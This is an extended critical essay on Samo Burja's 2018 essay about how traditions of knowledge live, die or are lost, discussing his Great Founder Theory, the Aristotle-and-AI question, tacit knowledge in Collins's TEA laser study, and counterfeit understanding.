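# Samo Burja's "On the Loss and Preservation of Knowledge" (2018)

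## The essay, its author and how it was published

*On the Loss and Preservation of Knowledge* is a 2018 essay by Samo Burja, a writer and consultant, on how bodies of knowledge pass from one generation to the next and how they are lost. Burja begins by asking how a researcher whose programme of work is too large for one lifetime can make sure that other people carry it on. He then asks whether someone who wants to know what Aristotle would have thought of artificial intelligence should read Aristotle or take the word of modern Aristotle scholars. Both problems depend on whether understanding really passes down a line of people, from the researcher to future successors in the first case and from Aristotle to today's scholars in the second.

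Burja defines a tradition of knowledge as a body of knowledge that successive generations of scholars or practitioners have worked on successfully. His examples include philosophical schools, religious rituals, the craft of making a wooden toy horse, and senior engineers' sense of how a codebase really works. He calls a tradition living if the understanding has been passed on, dead if only the texts and outward forms have survived, and lost if almost nothing has. The essay mentions AI only in the question about Aristotle. It does not discuss AI safety research or the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason better, although Burja posted it on LessWrong, that community's main forum.

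Burja wrote the essay, not the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In the note above the LessWrong text, he calls it an excerpt from his upcoming book on "great founder theory" and refers readers to SamoBurja.com for the original. The computer scientist William Gasarch also names Burja as the author in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), a review of the book that later reprinted the essay.

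In 2017 Burja founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that investigates political and institutional conditions for clients. By 2020, when Palladium published *Digital Salon with Samo Burja*, an interview with two of its editors, he also held research fellowships at the Long Now Foundation, where he studied how institutions endure, and at the Foresight Institute. His consulting may partly explain why much of the essay is a list of symptoms and causes, closer to a diagnostic manual than to a history of any one tradition.

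### Great Founder Theory

The essay is part of a larger argument, and some of its vocabulary makes sense only in that context. In his book draft *Great Founder Theory*, Burja (2018) starts from the idea of a theory of history, an explanation of how things generally happen in the world. Everybody acts on one, he argues, mostly without noticing. When journalists explained Barack Obama's election in 2008, some credited the man and his campaign, others the political circumstances, and others a shift in the culture. Each explanation reflected a view of what causes events. A complete theory would involve too many factors for anyone to use, so Burja looks for the few with disproportionately large effects.

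Burja argues that a small number of institutions that really work sustain a society, and that exceptional founders build them while everyone else imitates them imperfectly. He uses "institution" to mean a zone of close coordination maintained by automated systems. These systems include the rules, offices and routines that keep people working together without anyone having to decide afresh each day. Founders also introduce what he calls social technologies, such as a code of laws, a form of organised religion or a way of running an army. Burja told Palladium that new social technologies are scarce and that this scarcity is a significant bottleneck in the history of civilisations, whereas many people assume that they appear once conditions are right.

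The older great man theory also explains history through remarkable individuals, but it focuses on their deeds. Burja would look at a general's military reforms rather than his victory. In Napoleon's case, he points to the organisation of conscription, a command system in which subordinates made many of the decisions, a legal code that much of Europe kept after driving out the French armies, and the image of the man of destiny, which later rulers tried to copy. A founder can also start outside the centre of society, as Joseph Smith did when he started Mormonism on the fringe of American society and built a new centre around himself. But founders have to work with the materials around them, and they can finish only so much in a lifetime.

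Burja describes himself as "kind of a determinist" and accepts that societies produce their founders. But he claims that nobody can predict when a founder will appear or what that person will know, so it is sensible to take founders as given and study what they do. This approach is reasonable, though it makes the theory hard to test. If a historian recognises great founders by the institutions that outlasted them, lasting institutions will have had great founders by definition. Burja also says that if nobody in Silicon Valley believed in founders, it would still have about 80% of its companies but would lack the most interesting 20%. This is a guess, and it is similarly hard to test because no one can observe a Silicon Valley without that belief.

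The concepts of live players and the succession problem also matter for the essay. A live player is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things they have not done before, whereas a dead player works from a script. Institutions need live players because circumstances change until the founder's routines no longer fit, and someone following the script cannot write a new one. The succession problem is the difficulty of handing on an institution in working order. The founder has to pass on both the power to direct the institution and the skill to do so, because an heir with only the power can run it but not repair it, while a deputy with only the skill can see what has gone wrong but has no authority to fix it.

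The essay connects to the theory because skill is a kind of knowledge. Institutions survive by transmitting skill, and whatever makes it hard to hand on a philosophy or a craft will also make it hard to hand on the ability to run an organisation. Burja also holds that a tradition of knowledge needs an institution to maintain it, and that this institution needs a great founder, a solution to the succession problem and occasional repair by live players. If institutions and the transmission of skill do depend on each other, a failure in one will spread to the other, which partly explains why Burja treats decay as the normal case.

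Burja regarded another chapter, *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, as the heart of the book, rather than the essay on knowledge. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, he described the whole draft as an extension and "decompression" of that chapter. The critic had picked out three of the chapter's claims: that among institutions of any one type a few outperform the rest by orders of magnitude, that the institutions people see around them work well enough to persist because the others have disappeared, and that founding a new institution is much easier than repairing a broken one. The critic agreed with much of this but objected to the way the chapter makes bold claims in quick succession, based on anecdotes and simple models.

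Burja replied that the evidence is in the pieces the chapter links to, and that he writes sparely on principle. He wrote that the best argument, like the best proof, is the simplest valid one, and that scholarly ornament is easy to fake, as anyone who has done homework knows. There is some truth in this, and it is close to his worry in the essay about students who only appear to understand. But the comparison with proofs is poor, because a reader can check a short proof by working through it, while a short claim about why institutions fail depends on cases that the reader cannot produce by thinking harder.

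### From draft to manuscript

Burja published the essay first on his own site and then on LessWrong. By August 2018, his book draft was at version 1.43 and included a seven-page chapter called "Traditions of Knowledge", starting on page 10. The chapter is in the opening part, "Key Concepts", between the chapters on social technology and on live and dead players. It lays the groundwork for later chapters on competition for power, empires and succession. A revised manuscript followed in 2020.

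The text now on LessWrong is almost certainly a revision of the one its first readers saw. The best evidence comes from a commenter who quoted the sentences about Aristotle in order to question them. In the quotation, they begin with "Let's say you are". In the present text, those words introduce the researcher with too large a subject, and Aristotle comes second, after "Or say you are". Gasarch, who read the essay in print, also describes it as beginning with Aristotle, so the printed book seems to preserve the older order. The researcher's problem, which now opens the essay, must have been added later or moved up from further down.

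Burja probably also added examples after the essay was first published. One commenter found it "a bit vague" and, like another, asked for more examples, but the current text has plenty: Torah scribes who restart a scroll after a single error, Napoleon riding unannounced into camp to inspect his troops, and a Japanese building firm that adopts sons-in-law as apprentices and heirs. A third commenter brought up Mortimer Adler's *How to Read a Book* as a new point, and Burja now cites it. Any one of these readers could have overlooked something, but the three comments and the altered opening together suggest that he revised the text.

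A neighbouring chapter shows the same pattern. In *On Building Theories of History*, the LessWrong version of the first chapter, Burja gives new social media sites and a drift away from George W. Bush's conservatism as possible reasons for Obama's victory. The 2020 manuscript has the same wording. In the August 2018 draft, he instead suggested that Bush had ruined any Republican's chances and that the country was moving towards empowering African-Americans.

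Some of the criticism posted under the essay was therefore probably fair to the earlier version, which had fewer examples. The new examples only partly address it. They make the ideas easier to understand, but Burja chose each one to illustrate a point he had already made and did not look for cases that might contradict his points.

### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, singling it out for readers' attention. The moderator who wrote the notice cited the importance of working out which sources of knowledge people can trust and the thoroughness of Burja's list of considerations, but also found the long list dull to read and admitted to skimming. Another reader later wrote that this was the one post of Burja's that had stuck with them, and attributed that to an interest in building intellectual institutions.

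The essay then entered the forum's first annual review, in which users nominated posts from 2018 that they valued, wrote assessments and voted. According to the *2018 Review* results, 59 of 430 eligible voters took part, and they judged 75 posts. Each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes used disproportionately more of them. One voter used 465 points to mark a single post down by 30. Burja's essay was not among the top fifteen posts or on the separate list of leading posts that were not about AI. Its exact rank would mean little, because the median post drew 17 votes, and two or three people with moderately strong opinions could shift a post by about ten positions. Every post had at least five votes in its favour, and all but one, a post on mathematical logic, had at least one against, so Burja's essay had supporters and at least one detractor.

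The review led to a book, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, which the forum's own press published in 2020 after opening pre-orders on 1 December. Its five small volumes collect 44 of the more than 2,000 posts that appeared in 2018. Burja's essay is in the volume called *Coordination*, with four pieces on game theory and one on prediction markets. This placement emphasizes the researcher's problem, which is one of cooperation between people who may never meet. The editors could easily have put the essay in *Epistemology*, since the Aristotle problem is about whom to believe.

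Gasarch liked *Coordination* best of the five volumes and counted Burja's essay among its highlights, though this is mild praise because he named seven of the volume's ten essays. His general complaints about the book were that some authors give no examples and that many use their own terms as though everyone knew them. The second complaint applies to Burja, who mentions great founders, the succession problem and live players in three consecutive sentences without explaining any of them.

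Gasarch did like Burja's phrase "counterfeit understanding" enough to put it in a list of new words worth keeping. He glossed it as knowing the words but not their meaning, and gave an example from mathematics. Students learn the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, then change the 2 to a 4 and "prove" that the square root of 4 is irrational, although it is 2. The original proof assumes that √2 equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms, so that p² = 2q². Then 2 divides p², and therefore 2 divides p. A little more algebra shows that 2 also divides q, which contradicts the assumption of lowest terms. With 4 in place of 2, the student writes that 4 divides p² and therefore 4 divides p. That doesn't follow, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The altered proof looks like the real one line by line, so only someone who knows why the step works for 2 will see that it fails for 4.

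Gasarch suspected that Aristotelian philosophy has not survived well enough to answer the question about Aristotle and AI. He offered this as his own opinion and did not support it with the signs Burja gives for telling a living tradition from a dead one.

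## Living, dead and lost traditions, and how to tell them apart

Burja sorts traditions of knowledge by what happened when one generation tried to hand them to the next. A tradition is living if its body of knowledge reached people who comprehend it. His example is cryptography. The knowledge doesn't have to be strictly accurate, so a school of astrologers who understood their predecessors' methods would count as a living tradition even if their predictions were bad.

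A dead tradition keeps its outward forms, such as its texts, but its followers don't fully understand how to practise it. Burja's examples are scholars who can recite Aristotle but can't use arguments as he did, and Buddhist monks who chant the instructions for meditation instead of meditating. One LessWrong reader found "dead" a confusing word for something that people still pass on, and thought "corrupted" might be closer.

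A tradition is lost when the people who have the knowledge die without successors and leave no substantial record of it. Burja's examples include many of the rival philosophical schools of ancient China and the theology of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose beliefs are known only from their critics.

These definitions depend on whether a tradition's understanding is passed on and whether its writings survive. If the understanding is passed on, the tradition is living even if nobody ever wrote anything down, as with the craft of making a toy horse. A dead tradition is fairly easy to tell from a lost one, because anyone can check whether its own writings exist. Telling a living tradition from a dead one is harder, because understanding comes in degrees and many students presumably grasp only part of what their teachers knew. Burja does not say how much understanding a tradition can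 lose before it counts as dead.

Later in the essay, Burja widens "living" to include any tradition whose founders are still alive and practising. This conflicts with his definition of a tradition, which requires several generations of successful work. It also means that if a founder is still working but the students have all learned only to repeat the founder's phrases, the tradition counts as living even though it has not been passed on, as the narrower definition requires. The wider definition is reasonable in one respect, because a living founder can still notice the problem and teach better students. But it gives no reassurance to the researcher in Burja's opening problem, who wants the work to continue after death, because the programme will count as living while the researcher is alive and practising, whether or not any student could continue it.

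### Strong and weak signs

Burja recommends looking for signs that a tradition exists, then asking how strongly those signs indicate that understanding has been passed on. He ranks the signs in a figure, roughly from the best indicators of a living tradition to the worst. If an investigator finds only weak signs, he says, the tradition is probably dead.

One reader tested the ranking by listing signs before reading the essay, and agreed with Burja that a tradition's output is the strongest signal. The reader had considered shared methods and concepts but dismissed them as too easy to fake. After reading the essay, the reader decided that they still count as evidence and work well where people have little to gain by faking them. The reader had not thought of physical location as a sign.

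Burja warns against relying on a location. A school's buildings can outlast everyone who understood what it taught, so an investigator has to trace how the knowledge was passed on. He suggests following chains of masters and apprentices and comparing their works to see whether they share methods, concepts and ideas. He also considers such a chain itself a good sign, because he thinks apprenticeship is an especially effective way to teach, though his only example is a Japanese building firm.

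A sign is useful to the extent that it is more common among living traditions than among dead ones. Suppose one tradition in ten is living, in keeping with Burja's view that decay is the normal case. If a surviving building is 1.2 times as common among living traditions as among dead ones, finding one raises the chance that a tradition is living from 10% to about 12%. If a chain of apprentices with shared methods is twenty times as common, finding one raises the chance from 10% to about 69%. These numbers are illustrative. Several weak signs together may be little more informative than one, since a building, a library and a famous name often come from the same institution and survive for the same reason.

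Burja's rule about missing strong signs works only if the investigator would have found such signs had they existed. Someone studying a present-day engineering firm can ask who trained whom. For an ancient school, the record of who taught whom may have been lost even though the teaching was good, so the lack of a visible chain is much weaker evidence that the tradition was dead.

Shared concepts are also easier for an outsider to spot than shared methods. Scholars who can only recite Aristotle would still use all of his terms. To tell them apart from people who can argue as he did, an investigator would have to watch them work on a problem Aristotle never discussed and judge the result. Judging is manageable in cryptography, where a broken code is plainly a bad one, but much harder in philosophy.

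### Should a reader trust the Aristotle scholars?

Burja applies the distinction to the question of what Aristotle would have thought about AI. If the Aristotelian tradition is dead, he argues, the expertise of the modern "authorities" will not help. Spelled out in full, the argument looks something like this:

1. To say what Aristotle would have thought about something new, a person must be able to reason as Aristotle did.
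2. People get that ability only from others who have it, through a living tradition.
3. The Aristotelian tradition is dead.
4. Modern authorities on Aristotle therefore can't say what he would have thought about AI.
5. Anyone who wants to know should read Aristotle instead.

Burja says only that the tradition may have died, although his example of the reciting scholars suggests he leans towards thinking it did. Some historical evidence supports this. Aristotle founded his school in Athens in about 335 BC. It declined after the middle of the third century BC, and the Roman general Sulla destroyed its home, the Lyceum, in 86 BC. In the same century Andronicus of Rhodes published the works of Aristotle that people read today. Sharples, in *Peripatetic school*, divides the later history of Aristotelian philosophy into phases before and after this publication, because it renewed interest in the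 works. If readers had to rediscover the works, the teaching that was supposed to accompany them had probably weakened.

But the later work on Aristotle doesn't look like recitation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), philosophers wrote so many commentaries on him that the main modern edition runs to 15,000 pages, and the commentaries reflect how they taught philosophy in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Commentators on Aristotle* likewise treats the commentary as an important way of doing philosophy in late antiquity. From about AD 200 to 600 the commentators were mostly Neoplatonists, who followed a later form of Plato's philosophy. The work resumed in the Islamic world in the ninth century and in Byzantium in the eleventh. So the transfer of Aristotle's thought had long gaps and depended partly on a rival school, but many of the people involved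 could certainly argue about the ideas as well as repeat them.

Even if the tradition did die, the experts may still be useful, because much of what they know doesn't depend on an unbroken line of teaching from Aristotle. For example, in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, Galluzzo (2024) asks where self-moving machines belong in Aristotle's account of the world, drawing mainly on a text about how animals move, another about how embryos develop, and the first book of the *Politics*. In the *Politics* passage, quoted in an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center, Aristotle imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and says that masters would then have no need of slaves.

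Galluzzo concludes that automata don't undermine Aristotle's sharp distinction between natural and artificial things. A living thing has its own ends, while the purpose of an artefact, even the most complex automaton, depends on the ends of its maker. One might guess from this that Aristotle would probably have classed an AI system as a tool whose purposes come from its designers. The guess may be wrong, since he never met a machine that could hold a conversation. Still, a newcomer trying to work out Aristotle's view of AI would be unlikely to start with embryos. Galluzzo knows where to look, and readers can check the reasoning against the texts without asking who taught Galluzzo.

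People who reason as Aristotle did can also come to disagree with him. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, argue that his approach to ethics is the best available framework for dealing with AI. They start from his view of humans as rational, social animals who communicate through language, and conclude that people should build AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help humans flourish. They add that nobody should try to build machines with human-level reason, and that using such machines as tools would be immoral because it would repeat Aristotle's mistake of defending slavery on the grounds that some people are natural slaves.

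Aristotle probably wouldn't have shared that objection, because he made the mistake himself. Ober and Tasioulas call his views on slavery and women "grotesquely mistaken" and keep his framework without them. They also derive from it a more participatory democracy than any leading state now has, although Aristotle had serious doubts about democracy. Burja would expect this of a living tradition, in which people use a founder's principles to produce new work. But their work is a guide to what an Aristotelian should think today, which sometimes differs from what Aristotle would have thought.

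The step from distrusting the experts to reading Aristotle without them is the weakest part of the argument. If the texts are enough to teach a person to think as Aristotle did, then scholars who have spent their careers on them have had the best chance to learn. If the texts aren't enough, a newcomer won't learn it from them either. Burja could reply that universities select scholars for the wrong skills, so a determined outsider might see what they miss. That may be true in particular cases, but somebody would have to show it, since the death of the tradition doesn't.

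*Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI* (Kakas, 2025) is an outsider's reading of Aristotle. Kakas is an AI researcher and says he is not an Aristotle scholar. He credits Aristotle with the idea that made AI conceivable, that reasoning has a structure independent of its subject. If all As are Bs and all Bs are Cs, then all As are Cs, whatever the letters stand for. This holds even when the premises are false, so if all bananas have four legs and everything with four legs runs, then all bananas run.

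But Kakas thinks this kind of certainty is the wrong basis for AI. He prefers Aristotle's dialectic, the weighing of arguments for and against a claim, because it allows conclusions that further information can overturn. He may well be right about dialectic, but he also co-founded a company called Argument Theory, whose name suggests a similar approach, so he may have a stake in finding a foundation for it in Aristotle.

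Kakas recognizes this danger. He distinguishes the man who lived in ancient Greece from the Aristotle whom readers construct, who depends on their perspective and the culture of their time. He places his own account in the second category and says he is open to correction on the details. Aristotle scholars are best placed to correct him, so even someone who reads Aristotle directly has good reason to consult them. A weaker version of Burja's argument still holds. Being called an authority is not enough to justify deference, and a reader should ask to see how the authority derives the conclusion from the texts.

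### Three questions in one

The most useful criticism in the LessWrong comments was that Burja runs three questions together:

- Can anyone today say something correct about the tradition's origin?
- Has the tradition passed down its original knowledge accurately?
- Is the tradition productive now?

The commenter's main example was mathematics, which is obviously a living tradition but would not help anyone work out what Archimedes would have made of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Archimedes's school died "under a Roman sword", yet a historian who knew some mathematics could make a decent guess. The commenter judged that mathematics is productive but has not preserved its original knowledge, and that historians, rather than mathematicians, can speak about its origin. The commenter thought that members of the Catholic ethical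 tradition can speak about its origin and have kept some of its original content, but that the tradition is not very productive today.

The verdict on mathematics is a little harsh. Archimedes proved that a sphere fills two thirds of the cylinder that just encloses it. Students can now derive this in a few lines of calculus, and his own method is mostly no longer taught. Burja could also point out that mathematicians still rely on deductive reasoning, which is his own example of a generating principle, a way of thinking that produced a tradition's knowledge and can extend it. A modern mathematician might therefore predict fairly well whether Archimedes, after some years of catching up, would accept a particular proof. But skill in deduction isn't enough to predict whether he would have found the Riemann hypothesis interesting.

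Another commenter asked how much even the most "living" Christian traditions can reveal about what Jesus thought. Differences between living traditions presumably mean that at least one has changed, the commenter argued, unless the earliest followers already disagreed and each branch kept a different early view. Burja also lists schools with long histories of arguing against each other, including Calvinists and Arminians within Protestantism, and Sunni and Shia Muslims. If two living branches both claim to preserve the same founder's teaching but contradict each other about what it was, they can't both be right, so being alive does not guarantee that a tradition is faithful to its origin.

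The same commenter gave the Rig Veda, a collection of ancient Sanskrit hymns, as nearly the opposite case. The hymns had existed for about a thousand years before writing came to India, and the oldest known manuscripts date from some fifteen hundred years after that. Much of the meaning was lost, even though the wording survived very well. According to the commenter, the text was mostly unintelligible until the rise of modern historical linguistics, earlier interpretations were mostly wrong, and much of it is still obscure. "Mostly unintelligible" is probably too strong, since later Sanskrit kept much of the vocabulary, but the general picture is sound.

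The Rig Veda is hard to place in Burja's scheme. The skill of reciting the hymns exactly passed from teacher to student for centuries, so the tradition of recitation was living, but the tradition of understanding what the hymns say was largely dead. Burja allows for traditions within traditions, and this looks like one. The case also counts against the premise that understanding comes only through a living line of teachers, because the linguists who recovered much of the meaning stood outside that line and worked from the text and their knowledge of related languages.

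So the criticism is largely right, but it affects Burja's two opening problems differently. The researcher planning a programme for future generations needs the programme to stay productive and, ideally, faithful to its original aims. The person asking about Aristotle needs only someone who can explain the tradition's origin correctly, who may be a historian outside the tradition.

The same split explains a disagreement in the comments over textbooks. One reader cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that students in a living field learn from texts that later authors have rewritten for clarity rather than from the original works. The reader took this as a further sign that a field is living, because people who can restate an idea in different words have usually understood it. A reply cited the philosopher Mortimer Adler, who favoured original texts. On this view, originals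 are already known to transmit the knowledge, while textbooks only sometimes do.

For very old books, Adler's argument is weaker than it sounds. Aristotle's first students had Aristotle to explain things, so their learning doesn't prove that the texts alone could have taught them. But the two positions are compatible if they apply to different goals. A modern textbook is a good way for a physics student to learn mechanics, but someone who wants to know what Newton thought has to read Newton.

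By Kuhn's test, Aristotle scholarship looks like the study of a past thinker, because its students still work through the original texts. Kakas, however, traces Aristotle's logic through Leibniz and Boole to Gottlob Frege, whose late nineteenth-century system became what logicians now call classical logic. Students learn that system from textbooks, and many never read Aristotle. Logicians and computer scientists therefore carry on the part of his work that most clearly passes Kuhn's test, though few of them would call themselves Aristotelians.

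## How understanding is passed on, and how it is counterfeited

Students can learn Frege's logic from a textbook without meeting anyone who knew Frege. But Burja thinks a tradition stays alive only if each generation passes on its results together with ways of checking new work against reality, ways of correcting errors that arise in transmission, and the generating principles behind the results.

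The formula for solving quadratic equations shows how these differ. An equation of the form ax² + bx + c = 0 has the solutions

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

Suppose a school has taught the quadratic formula by rote for generations, and at some point a copyist left out the 4 in b² − 4ac. Its students now solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and get about 4.68 and 0.32 instead of 3 and 2. A student who puts 4.68 back into the equation gets about 4.5 rather than 0, which shows that the formula is wrong but not how to correct it. A student with an older copy can restore the 4. If every copy has the mistake, somebody has to work the formula out again.

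Completing the square is the way to do that. Dividing by a and moving the constant gives x² + (b/a)x = −c/a. Adding (b/2a)² to both sides makes the left side a perfect square, so (x + b/2a)² = (b² − 4ac)/4a². Taking the square root and subtracting b/2a gives the formula, with the 4 back in place. The same method finds the centre of a circle from its equation. Someone who knows it can therefore rebuild what the school lost and also solve new problems, which someone who has only memorised the formula cannot do.

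Burja's own examples are weaker. He offers oral examinations at medieval universities, surprise performance reviews and Napoleon's inspections as checks against reality. In each, a senior person judges a junior one, so if the examiners share a mistake, a candidate who repeats it will pass. He also exaggerates the strictness of Torah scribes, who may scrape off and correct most errors. They can't erase a name of God, but if a mistake would require erasing one, they normally replace the sheet rather than the scroll. Allowing corrections is probably better for accuracy, since a scribe who had to start again after every slip would be tempted to overlook some.

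Checking against reality can also conflict with fidelity to the original. An astronomer who finds that the founder's figure for the length of the year is slightly off can either correct it or preserve it. Burja answers that people who hold the generating principles can extend a tradition while remaining faithful to it. This works if the founder made a slip in applying a sound method, but if the method itself is wrong, they have to choose between correcting it and staying faithful to it.

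### Can people write the principles down?

Burja says that generating principles must pass implicitly for people to truly understand them, because the production of knowledge is almost always too difficult to put into words. But he then praises attempts to write them down, such as Adler's *How to Read a Book*. If Adler's book can teach anyone to read well, "must" is too strong. Deductive reasoning, Burja's other example of a generating principle, makes the problem worse, since logicians have written down its rules in great detail.

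Even deduction has a part that rules can't supply. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further rule, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees and adds the rule to its premises, but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding rules forever without changing this. At some point a person has to make the inference without being given another rule.

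The physical chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave a more general account of why this happens. People can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and may have a wrong theory of it. While riding, they rely on many small muscular movements but attend to the ride as a whole. If they concentrate on the movements, they ride worse. Polanyi thought intellectual skills have the same structure. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but he considered this knowledge useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

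Polanyi accepted that studying the movements in a skill can help in training, but said that such studies are always incomplete, because the learner must still discover the knack of putting the movements together. The management scholar Tsoukas similarly criticises the widely adopted idea that tacit knowledge is merely waiting to be converted into explicit knowledge, but adds that people can still discuss the skilled things they do.

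Burja's two statements are compatible if he means that some part of a generating principle must always be passed on through practice. On that reading, the researcher in his opening problem should both write the method down and train people in it.

### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Burja argues that a tradition of knowledge can die when people fail to pass on its tacit knowledge. He imagines a craftsman who writes instructions for making a wooden toy horse without realising that the pressure on the tools matters as much as the motions. The sociologist Collins (1974) studied a similar real case in *The TEA Set*.

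The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Such lasers were hard to build because at high pressure an electric current tends to jump across the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly through it. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one working in early 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment was fairly cheap, at roughly £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

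In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and, later, people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The case suited his purpose because anyone could tell whether the knowledge had arrived by whether the laser worked. He found the laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, which might have missed an isolated group working only from journals. But he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work, and found no such group.

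Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. He traced twelve transfers of the technique between laboratories, all of which depended on visits, telephone calls or people moving. In four of them, somebody spent a long time at the other laboratory. His interviewees also described two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

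The laboratory that designed one model supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct but led people to take great care over something that hardly mattered. The inductance of a transformer, which everyone thought insignificant, turned out to be crucial in one laser.

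This is good evidence that written instructions often fail, but weaker evidence that they must. The scientists were competing, and some withheld information on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. If authors leave things out deliberately, their readers' failure is little evidence of what a full account could achieve. Collins mentions one later article with scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers. When he wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build from it, but its members had first telephoned the authors and changed the electrode material as a result.

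Collins also warned that his case probably favoured his argument more than most would, because the field was new and the work was done by hand. A teacher is also not always necessary. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version, and Collins accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without reading about it.

The case also raises a problem for Burja's claim that a living tradition requires comprehension. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the advanced laser worked, yet the laboratories still passed on the ability to build lasers. Either practical skill counts as comprehension, or a tradition can stay alive for a while without comprehension.

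In a later study, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguished five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge, which experts keep to themselves or journals have no room for.
- Mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge, which people can convey by pointing or demonstrating but not in words or pictures.
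- Unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something important without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit.
- Uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language without knowing how.

The toy horse is mostly a case of unrecognised knowledge. Once the craftsman notices that pressure matters, he can at least write "press lightly", although an apprentice may need to feel how lightly. The example therefore only weakly supports the idea that some knowledge can never be put into words. Collins expected much unrecognised knowledge to become explicit as a science matures.

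Collins suggested that scientists report how many attempts a result first took them and how many it still takes. A reader who knows that the experts needed 150 attempts is less likely to give up after ten.

Collins later argued that an important form of tacit knowledge is located in society rather than in individuals, who draw on it as parasites do, according to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. If so, the chains of masters and apprentices that Burja recommends tracing don't fully explain how knowledge is passed on, because an apprentice also needs to live among people who share the practice.

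### Knowledge that outsiders can only infer

Burja's companion piece, *Intellectual Dark Matter*, extends the point from crafts to society as a whole. Physicists infer that dark matter exists because many galaxies would fly apart if they contained only the matter that astronomers can see. Burja argues that institutions would similarly fail if they ran only on publicly visible knowledge, so they must also rely on a great deal of knowledge that outsiders can't see. This hidden knowledge is mainly lost, proprietary or tacit. The TEA laser involved at least the last two kinds, since the scientists kept some of what they knew secret and could not have stated the rest.

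Inferring hidden knowledge is reasonable when a laser works but its published description doesn't. It is riskier when an institution merely does well. One reader asked how anyone could rule out luck or fraud in a successful investment fund, since fraud would look just like hidden knowledge. A partial answer in the comment thread was that the fund had lasted twenty years, which made luck unlikely, and took money only from current and past employees and their families, which made fraud unlikely. Both points are plausible but specific to that fund. Burja also claims that hidden knowledge far exceeds visible knowledge in scope and importance, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

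### Masters, teachers and counterfeits

Burja wants a living tradition to produce both masters and teachers. Masters, whom he distinguishes from students and mere experts, can preserve, extend or, if necessary, reconstruct the tradition. Teachers are far more numerous, and their main job is to prevent counterfeit understanding, in which a student appears to understand but doesn't. This can happen because students repeat the teacher's statements without grasping them, because they cheat, or because the teacher can't tell real understanding from counterfeit.

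The two roles need different skills. Burja notes that even a master may be bad at judging whether someone else understands, so a tradition could have brilliant practitioners and still fill up with people who only sound like them. But the failed go-betweens in the laser study suggest that a teacher needs at least some practical ability. The laboratories that passed on the technique had all built a working laser, though they understood too little about it to be masters in Burja's sense.

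Burja thinks knowledge about introspection is especially easy to counterfeit because it is hard to verify. He also warns against assuming that institutions with material products transfer knowledge more easily, since a children's baseball coach is probably easier to train than a carver of totem poles or a maker of precision machine tools. That comparison is about how hard a skill is to learn, not how hard it is to fake. Skill in making machine tools is harder to fake than skill in coaching, because a buyer can measure what the tools cut.

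Standardised testing is the first cause Burja lists. He relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. To see why, suppose a test score is the sum of a student's understanding and an unrelated skill at taking tests. If understanding has four times the variance of test-taking skill, scores correlate with understanding at about 0.89. If uneven coaching raises the variance of test-taking skill to three times that of understanding, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though the test is the same.

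Burja proposes that masters change the tests now and then. This can work well, as when changing one number in a question exposed Gasarch's students, who "proved" that the square root of 4 is irrational. But someone has to understand the subject to write a new question that memorised methods can't answer. Assessment by masters has its own weaknesses, since students can learn to please a particular master much as they learn to pass a particular test.

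People can also hide a loss of skill by calling it a change of purpose. In Burja's example, a country that has forgotten how to make swords says that the style of combat now favours spears, and may go on saying so until an army with swords conquers it. Such a claim conceals a failure more than it causes one, though it removes the pressure to fix it. But purposes do change. One British laboratory bought a TEA laser after failing to build its own. Three of the seven laboratories in Collins's study mainly wanted the beam for other experiments, and buying a laser is sensible for a laboratory like that. An outsider can ask whether the new purpose came before or after the loss of skill, and whether the people involved could still do the old work if they needed to.

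Burja uses deconstruction in Western universities as an example of how hard it is to recognise mastery. He says that founders "such as Deleuze" had a close knowledge of the structures they deconstructed, which most professors who now teach deconstruction lack, so students copy the forms of a dead tradition. But deconstruction is usually credited to Jacques Derrida. Gilles Deleuze was a French philosopher of the same generation with a different project. Burja may be using "deconstruction" loosely for French postmodern theory in general, and his point about the founders would also hold for Derrida, since both men knew the history of philosophy very well.

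The mistake matters more for his verdict on the professors. Burja doesn't compare their work with the founders', so readers must rely on his judgement, and naming the wrong founder gives them little reason to trust it. The claim may still be true, but to support it someone would have to take recent deconstructive readings of, say, Plato and check whether the professors who wrote them understand him.

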